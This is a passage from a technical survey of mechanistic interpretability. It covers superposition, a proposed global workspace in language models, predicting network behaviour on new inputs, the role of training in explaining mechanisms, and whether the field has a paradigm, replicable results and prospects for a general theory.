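The superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, makes a sharper prediction. In a simple example, three features share two dimensions, with unit-length directions 120° apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero.

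| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature active on its own comes out perfectly, two active together come out weaker, and three cancel completely. A network can therefore save space in this way only if the features are rarely active together. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on artificial features and found that the networks stored more of them as the features became rarer.

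For toy networks, superposition is a good theory that predicts when a network should pack many features into a few dimensions and when this should fail. According to the theory, a network can't do this without errors if the features are often active together. Testing this in a language model requires a list of the model's features, which researchers usually get from sparse autoencoders. Because they designed sparse autoencoders on the assumption that superposition is true, finding a large dictionary of features this way is only weak evidence for superposition. The instability of such dictionaries doesn't refute it.

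### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious candidate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they argue that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something like the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small part of their results enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. People can report and reason with the contents of the workspace, while most other processing happens outside their awareness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

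They began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying the model's output matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

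The directions' effect on what the model reports is unsurprising, given how the team chose them. The theory is interesting because the model is also supposed to be able to activate the same directions on instruction, reason with them, pass them to many different operations and do without them in routine processing. This is co-explanation, since one set of directions would account for several abilities that could have been unrelated.

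In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active although the word never appeared. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

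According to the theory, a concept cannot drive this kind of reasoning from outside the J-space. To test this, the team used another method to find representations of the unspoken concepts, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the inside part gave the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, did so 28% of the time, but this fell to 6% when the team held the concept's J-space values fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space, as the theory requires.

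The theory also predicts that a swap should leave automatic tasks unaffected. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, a model that had read a Spanish passage named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define an automatic task, which risks making the prediction circular. Under that definition, no experiment could ever find an automatic task that needs the J-space. The prediction can be tested only if researchers decide on other grounds which tasks are automatic.

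The evidence that many operations can read the same directions is mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent correctly, but across 16 such operations the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would limit the theory's scope, or the directions may fail to capture how the model represents numbers, which would leave the theory intact. Without a test that separates these explanations, researchers could easily use the second to excuse a failure of the theory.

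The riskiest prediction was that, if silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, training a model to say something different when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which it had not been directly trained on. Removing the new representations from the J-space reversed most of the improvement, which makes it less likely that the training had simply made the model better behaved in general.

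The title refers to language models in general, but these results come from one company's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and the next step would be to repeat the swaps and ablations on models from other developers. The comparison with the brain is also partial, since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass and no clearly separate input processors. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The paper changed partly in response to their questions, which were useful criticism but not an independent replication of the results.

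### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Gurnee and colleagues tested their theory mostly by intervening on activations. A theory should also help predict what an unmodified network will do with new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses.

The networks could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point, so it rejects "())(", where the third symbol has no opening parenthesis to match. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could score perfectly with either one. Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but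 not the nesting rule.

They trained 15 networks for each combination of depth, number of heads and penalty on large weights, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. All scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, but they differed greatly on the new ones. Some followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight penalty, judged new strings by their first symbol, though none of them did this on ordinary strings.

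The team used each network's attention on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. Some attention heads attended differently to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

A harder test was to predict the behaviour of networks left out of the analysis. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

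| Predictor | Random networks left out | A whole training setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, knowing the network's depth and weight penalty was more useful than looking inside it. For unfamiliar settings, where researchers would most want a theory, those two values were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped.

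But the heads don't always cause the behaviour they predict. The team made attention uniform throughout each network, which removes the pattern. Networks with one type of head on the new strings then followed the nesting rule less, as expected, while those with another type followed it *more*. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict that a network will follow a rule even when the pattern works against that rule. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because it depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the team sorted them by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as the predictions did, removing the pattern tended to make networks with either type follow the nesting rule less.

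A second experiment used 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network could move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or correctly move the main one to give "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Of the networks with a head that attended to the main verb on ordinary sentences, 76% followed the correct rule. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all the networks did, so predicting the rule from the head was only modestly more precise than assuming that every network followed it. Ablating the heads also had almost no effect.

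Li and colleagues accept that such a head may be only a sign of the rule, but argue that prediction is still a worthwhile goal. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. A theory of a mechanism needs more than prediction, because something can predict an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made predictions from a proposed mechanism. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, and tried to predict whether its answers would be right after they had changed the prompts, for example by translating them or adding typing errors. For indirect object identification, the mechanism has a variable for the position of the relevant name. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

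1. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the activations that should hold the variable.
2. Insert them into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how often the outputs change as the proposed algorithm predicts.

If the inserted activations have the predicted effect, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, and its answer is likely to be right. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names, this method, called counterfactual simulation, scored 0.997 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten kinds of change and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods.

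The advantage was largest where researchers understood the task well. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the method did not clearly improve on confidence scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that law and algebra questions share little beyond their format, so the proposed mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does. This failure is helpful because it follows from the limits of the theory. However, the method has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can detect that a known mechanism has broken down but can't predict which prompts will break it.

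The study also found that some variables in early layers had strong causal effects when swapped but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computed these variables correctly even when its final answer was wrong. To predict errors, researchers need to find the step that fails.

Štefánik and colleagues want to extend such tests to olympiad mathematics. In their competition, entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as the same problem with different numbers. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems. In trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the model's activations predicted correctly 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses an account of how the model solves the problems,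 and no such account exists yet.

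## Must a theory explain how mechanisms arise in training?

The weights of a finished network determine what it does with any input, but knowing them isn't enough to explain why training produced those weights when others would have worked as well. A researcher could therefore describe a mechanism in full without knowing why it is there. Whether a theory has to explain this depends on what people want from it, and biologists have argued about a similar question since 1961.

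### Proximate and ultimate causes

In that year Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which act within an organism's own life, from ultimate causes, which lie in the history of natural selection. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire to fly south on 25 August. The proximate causes might include the shortening days and the bird's hormones. The ultimate cause is that ancestors with the same inherited behaviour reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that by "why" Mayr meant a cause further back in time, not a purpose the bird had.

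In these terms, how GPT-2 small picks out a name is a proximate question, and why training gave it heads that do this is roughly an ultimate one. The match isn't exact. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen expanded Mayr's distinction into four questions about a trait: its mechanism, its development during life, its evolutionary history and its adaptive value. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, counts both mechanism and development as proximate. Training resembles development because one network changes from random weights into its finished form. But it also resembles natural selection because it favours changes that reduce error, so the result suits the task.

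According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig, a biologist, argues that people who use Mayr's terms confuse the distinction between immediate and historical causes with the distinction between how a trait works and what it is for. The two distinctions can also differ in a network, where a component's history can explain why it exists even if it was useful only early in training and has no function now.

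### The argument for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a science of AI has to study training. Their title refers to film-makers who leave mistakes to be corrected after shooting. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", for example, the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues think most mechanistic interpretability researchers also start too late, because they describe what a finished model computes without asking why training produced that computation.

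They argue mainly that an account of the training process is more general than a circuit, because a circuit describes one set of weights, while the account applies to any model that the process produces. They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a model's properties from its training set-up, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. These abilities suggest understanding but don't guarantee it, since someone could succeed by fitting a curve to past runs or searching through settings until one worked.

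Scaling laws already predict a model's error, but few other properties are as predictable. Biderman and colleagues regard research on memorisation as a promising exception. Researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first tests on Pythia models found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different mechanisms, which qualifies the argument from generality. An account of training may therefore predict only how often each mechanism will appear, though that would still be much more informative than a single circuit diagram.

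### Changing when a structure appears

The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments that interfere with training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as a noun's adjective. Earlier researchers had shown that removing these heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues considered this weak evidence, because a finished network may perform badly without a part that it would not have needed if it had never developed it. They also found no correlation across random seeds between the strength of this attention pattern and the model's abilities.

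In ordinary training, the pattern appeared abruptly, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether one led to the other, the team added a term to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two such words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. The grammar test presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model has to give the grammatical one the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. These are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

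| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Error in predicting words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern lowered the grammar score. This doesn't seem to reflect a general loss of quality, because the models in which the pattern was encouraged predicted words even less well but had normal grammar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. That is a little strong, since the suppressed models still scored 67%, well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also makes it harder for any head to fetch information from a grammatical neighbour, so the score might have fallen more because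 of the lost information than because heads no longer specialised.

The timing experiments revealed something that nobody could have learned from a finished model. After a brief suppression, the pattern appeared earlier than usual and more strongly. But the suppressed networks began to improve by another strategy at around step 6,000, and if the penalty lasted beyond that point, the sudden rise in the pattern never came. The two strategies evidently compete, and which one gets established first affects what the network can learn later. (The small benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant in longer runs.)

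### Neurons left over from early training

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mostly to one class of image, such as a breed of dog. Removing them from the early and middle layers of a finished network does less harm than removing neurons at random, so it is odd that they exist. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason in ResNet-50, a classifier that they trained for 90 passes through a large set of images. They scored each neuron by

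$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the others. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell within a few more passes, though not to zero. Removing selective neurons did more damage in that early period than later. Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate, while those penalised only after one or more passes did almost as well as networks with no penalty. The team concludes that the selective neurons in trained networks are left over from a short period when they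 helped the network learn.

It is less certain how much the selective neurons help. When the team removed the penalty on selectivity after the first few passes through the training data, the network caught up within a few dozen more, so good final accuracy doesn't strictly depend on early selectivity. Encouraging selectivity didn't improve learning, and the team doesn't know how the neurons help.

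Biderman and colleagues use this study to warn about interpretable neurons in general, but the evidence doesn't support such a broad warning. A curve detector, for example, responds to curves without favouring any class of image, so the result doesn't apply to it. Selective neurons in the network's last layers also stayed important throughout training.

### Learning mechanics

Experiments like these explain one structure at a time. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a general mathematical theory of training, which they name learning mechanics. Just as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would describe how the architecture, data, task and learning rule together move a network through the space of possible weights. Researchers can measure all of this exactly, but training is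 so complex that the theory is still hard to build.

One success is predicting how the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changes with a network's width. With the usual set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each width. Theorists worked out how such settings should depend on width, writing the rate as $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{c}$ and deriving the exponent $c$. Developers can then find $\eta_0$ on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. This usefully predicts a setting for networks that nobody has trained yet, although Simon and colleagues say that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

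Learning mechanics describes averages and totals, and it doesn't predict which head will copy a name. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, which is more qualitative but can explain what a part means. They expect each field to help the other. Learning mechanics could define "feature" precisely and establish when common assumptions hold, for example that features are directions or that circuits occupy only a few components. It could also explain how mechanisms form. Interpretability researchers supply findings for theorists to explain. For example, they found waves in networks trained on modular addition, which theorists later derived from the training objective.

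Proponents of learning mechanics hope it will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology, though they expect this to take considerable time for language models. They also expect the theory to fail in many small or hand-crafted cases, which could include some of the networks whose mechanisms researchers understand best.

### Singular learning theory

Some interpretability researchers already use a different theory of training. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the shape of the error around a network's weights, and its supporters treat training as a series of transitions that depend on this shape. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty in the BERT experiment). Take all the nearby weight settings that raise the error by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this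 region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$. Here are three cases with two weights, $u$ and $v$:

| Rise in error | Shape of the region | $\lambda$ | Region shrinks by, when $\epsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | Disc | 1 | 100 times |
| $(u+v)^2$ | Strip | 1/2 | 10 times |
| $u^4$ | Strip | 1/4 | About 3 times |

In the second case, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount does not change the output, so the data determine only their sum. A low $\lambda$ means the weights can vary in many ways without affecting what the network does.

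A component that contributes more to a mechanism should be more tightly constrained. If so, measuring $\lambda$ automatically throughout training could show where and when a mechanism forms. Researchers have applied such methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but had no independently established mechanism at that scale to check the results against. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, provided one by studying how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. Using interventions alone, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had little effect.

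Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry with the effects of ablation at 154 checkpoints. One measure, the Fisher trace, describes how sharply the predictions change in response to small changes in a component's weights. Its changes between checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share.

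A count of constrained directions, which is closer to $\lambda$, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in ablation effects outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly inside it (0.09), where monitoring would most depend on it. At the end of training, estimates of $\lambda$ ranked components much as ablation did on the bracket task (0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text, for which the team had not identified a circuit. The team also found that the standard way of estimating $\lambda$ moves each weight by several times its usual size, which changes the predictions it should preserve.

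These results cover one model and one artificial task, but they give little reason to think that researchers can yet use geometry to locate a mechanism as it forms in a large model. Even a perfect detector would show only when the mechanism formed, and researchers would still have to work out why training favoured it.

### The argument for leaving training out

William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Natural selection later explained why animals have hearts, but it didn't correct Harvey's account of the pumping. Mayr held that proximate and ultimate causes answer different questions and are not alternatives, as Laland, Sterelny and colleagues note in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*. On this view, a proximate explanation is not flawed for lacking an ultimate one.

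A claim about how a finished network works can be true and testable without any reference to training. Two networks with the same architecture and weights respond identically to every ablation and patch, however they got those weights. Some networks, such as transformers that researchers compile from written programs, have mechanisms even though they were never trained.

Chen and colleagues are right that ablating a finished network can mislead, but experiments on training don't solve this problem because they test what helps a network learn. The selective neurons in ResNet-50 helped it learn but do little in the finished network, so someone who tested them only during training would have greatly overrated their current importance. To find out what a finished network uses, researchers need better interventions on that network.

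*More on how and why*, however, argues that Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes discourages biologists from considering how development influences evolution. Similarly, the strategy BERT already uses affects which others it can still learn. Training therefore produces mechanisms that influence what the network learns later.

### Which questions need an account of training?

| Question | Does the answer need an account of training? |
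|---|---|
| What does this head do in this network? | No |
| Does the network use this component now? | No |
| How will this network handle an unusual prompt? | No, if researchers know the mechanism well enough |
| Why does a component with no present use exist? | Yes |
| Why did this mechanism form when another would have worked? | Yes |
| Which untested networks will have it? | Usually |
| How can developers encourage or prevent it? | Usually, though trial and error may be enough |

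A mechanistic claim about one network requires only the answers in the first three rows, but a theory of a mechanism must also predict where the mechanism should occur and explain why. That requires some account of training.

A theory may not need to follow training step by step, though. Sometimes the architecture is enough. An ordinary one-layer transformer, for example, can't form the two-step induction circuit however long it trains. Other cases call for knowing which solutions training tends to produce. Networks trained on card shuffles more often learned the representations that need fewer neurons, which helps explain what they learned without a record of each run. The full history matters most when a mechanism depends on the order of events, as with leftover neurons, competing strategies and in-context learning that appears and then fades.

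Knowing which training settings produced which mechanism is less useful than knowing why they did. In Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks, the settings alone predicted the learned rule well for combinations already seen, but were almost useless for new ones. To predict the rule better for new combinations, researchers would have to know how depth and the penalty on large weights make one rule easier to learn than the other.

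## Is the field accumulating knowledge, and can it reach a general theory?

Mechanistic interpretability has produced many circuits, features and training experiments, but the field accumulates knowledge only if researchers can build on one another's results. Work on sparse autoencoders shows how uncertain it is that they can. Much of the field had spent a year or more improving the method when, in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving it lower priority. A reversal like this could mean that the field hasn't found its foundations yet, or that it is replacing its first foundations with better ones.

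### Does the field have a paradigm?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers don't agree on a theory or body of facts. Once it has one, most of them do "normal science", solving puzzles with the paradigm's tools.

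Anomalies are results that the paradigm can't easily explain. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers used Newton's laws to infer an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but no similar explanation worked. When enough anomalies accumulate, a field enters a crisis. Researchers question its basic assumptions and turn to philosophy until a new paradigm explains the anomalies better, as Einstein's theory of gravity did for Mercury's orbit.

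People often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, but Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind using simple neural networks.

| | In neuroscience and connectionism | In mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Many neurons share in representing one thing | Features are directions in activation space |
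| Method | Find the stimulus that most excites a neuron (1959) | Find the inputs that most activate a neuron |
| Method | Cool, burn or stimulate part of a brain | Ablate or patch a component |
| Method | Sparse coding (1996) | Sparse autoencoders |
| Typical contribution | A "Jennifer Aniston" neuron (2005) | A "Donald Trump" neuron (2021) |

Sharkey divides this paradigm into two smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that a network contained interpretable structure. But they struggled to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had described similar neurons in brains years earlier, so the field could have anticipated this problem by drawing more on neuroscience. The second wave began in 2022 with the study of superposition in toy networks, and sparse autoencoders became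 its main tool.

Sharkey thinks this second wave is now in crisis. Its anomalies include:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- The theory doesn't explain why features lie where they do relative to one another.
- A feature can split into several when the dictionary grows.
- A general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one has taken over its work, a problem known as absorption.
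- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers or heads.
- Attempts to use the features for practical tasks have had mixed results.

The field's recent interest in philosophy fits Kuhn's description of a crisis. Williams and colleagues, for example, argue that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners. But this interest is weak evidence of a crisis, because a young field without a paradigm would also have reason to consult philosophers.

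Sharkey tentatively suggests that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which he and others are developing. It splits a network's weights $\theta$, instead of its activations, into components that add up to the original:

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c.$$

The aim is to find components that each do one job. If a network stores "the sky is blue" in one component, researchers should be able to remove that component without changing the output on prompts about other things. The method looks for components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. Sharkey would then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

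In theory, this would deal with several of the anomalies. For instance, no mechanism could go missing, because the components must add up to the whole network. But infinitely many sets of components have the same sum, so the set researchers choose depends on how they measure simplicity. Sharkey acknowledged in 2025 that existing methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that the idea works in practice.

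Adam Shai, another researcher, was not convinced that parameter decomposition differs much from earlier work. He rewrote Sharkey's description with activations in place of weights and found that it read almost as well. Sharkey replied that he had never called the method a new paradigm, and that it was bound to resemble the second wave because it is meant to fix the second wave's problems. Shai also asked what researchers should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none, and Sharkey wasn't sure that the answer affects anyone's work. Sharkey also accepted that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. TsviBT, another commenter, asked what word people should use instead for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm.

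The dispute is partly about whether a paradigm has to solve problems. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quotes Kuhn's view that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. By that standard, inheriting concepts and tools isn't enough to give a field a paradigm, especially as Sharkey thinks computational neuroscience has made limited progress with them.

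Kuhn's account matters more in practice because some findings survive a change of paradigm better than others. Curve detectors and induction heads survived the move from neurons to dictionary features. Researchers had tested them by reading weights and intervening on components, and those results stand whatever the basic unit of a network turns out to be. A catalogue of autoencoder features is more vulnerable because its entries depend on the autoencoder that produced them.

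### Replication, negative results and benchmarks

Replication should be unusually easy in this field because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. Rerunning someone's code on the same weights and prompts therefore catches programming errors but little else. Researchers learn more about a mechanism from a replication that changes the prompts, the method or the network.

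Replications of this kind have had mixed results. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT, but in a different dataset, quite different sentences activated it most. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Merullo and colleagues did find most of the circuit for indirect object identification again in a larger GPT-2 model. When Stander and colleagues repeated the study of networks trained on group operations, they reached a different explanation.

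Some groups now work directly on replication. Second Look Research aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, and Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. Other researchers can use the notebooks to check and extend a result, though mostly to test whether it can be reproduced, which is the easier part of checking it.

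Publishing negative results matters for a similar reason. Otherwise, other teams may waste months on a method that has already failed. DeepMind published such a result on sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and reported that this was mostly false.

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same problems. The best-known is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It separately scores methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

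That result is useful evidence against a popular tool, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Distributed alignment search is trained on the variable it has to find, while an autoencoder learns its features without information about which variable the test will use. The benchmark also measures how well a method works on chosen tasks and models, so a high score doesn't establish that a mechanism exists in other networks. InterpBench uses partly artificial transformers with known circuits, so the right answer is certain, but the networks are less realistic.

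### A record of which claims rest on which

Lan and colleagues argue that much of what researchers know about published findings never reaches a paper. For example, someone fails to reproduce a result and says so on a chat server, or a short experiment reveals a problem but is too small to publish. They propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep adding such evidence to a shared platform after a paper is published. The platform would host replications, criticism and partial results, and would credit the people who contribute them. Peer review would continue alongside it.

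The platform would also record what each claim depends on. For example, the claim that induction heads do most few-shot learning assumed that the token-loss difference was a good guide to few-shot learning. When Yin and Steinhardt found that it wasn't, a record of dependencies would have shown every claim that relied on the assumption. An ordinary citation points to a whole paper without specifying which experiment or assumption matters.

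Lan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to trace these dependencies and a form of probabilistic logic to update each claim's credibility, with people checking the results. They also propose that the community turn common lessons into guidelines over time, citing precedents such as MIAME, which specifies what biologists should report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

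One objection to standards is that they could discourage new ideas in a field that still doesn't know which practices are best. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of quality. Another objection is that nobody needs to audit the explanation behind a method that works in practice. They answer that "works" also needs a definition, since a method for steering a model may succeed on one benchmark and fail in use.

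The record of dependencies seems the most valuable part because it addresses a problem the field has already had, but it is also the hardest to maintain. If the system links two claims wrongly, it will spread the error automatically. The probabilities may also look more precise than the judgements behind them. In 2026 the platform was still a proposal without users, and Lan and colleagues consider attracting them a major challenge.

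### Are networks too complex for compact explanations?

Better records would help researchers compare mechanisms, but a general theory also requires mechanisms that people can understand. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that large networks have such mechanisms. They regard these networks as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions and can't be seen in any single part. Meteorologists don't track every molecule to predict the weather, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

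They also argue from compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short summary would also lose the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

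This is a strong argument against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against a general theory, which doesn't have to contain every detail of what it covers. The theory of natural selection takes a few pages to state, although a human genome has about three billion letters. Similarly, a short account might explain how language models retrieve facts without listing those facts. It would still leave open what a particular model will do in a rare case, which is a serious limitation for anyone who needs a safety guarantee.

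Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. They list disappointments with neuron visualisations, saliency maps, the BERT and Chinchilla studies and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list is selective, since it includes saliency maps, which don't describe a mechanism, but leaves out induction heads and the networks trained on modular addition, where several kinds of evidence agree. It is better evidence that the field has overrated new tools than that networks lack mechanisms.

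They instead recommend representation engineering, which studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons. They note that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove an entire layer, so the organisation may matter more than any individual part. This is a good reason to describe models at a higher level, but mechanisms have organisation too, and their parts can be spread over many neurons. For example, researchers could treat a pattern that controls honesty as one part of a mechanism once they know what produces and uses it.

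### What the complexity results show

Another objection is that a compact circuit may exist but take too long to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Researchers therefore need a search method that avoids testing most sets.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many circuit-discovery problems are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. These include several versions of finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. Unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong, no method can solve every case of these problems efficiently. Many of the problems remain hard even if researchers accept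 an approximate answer.

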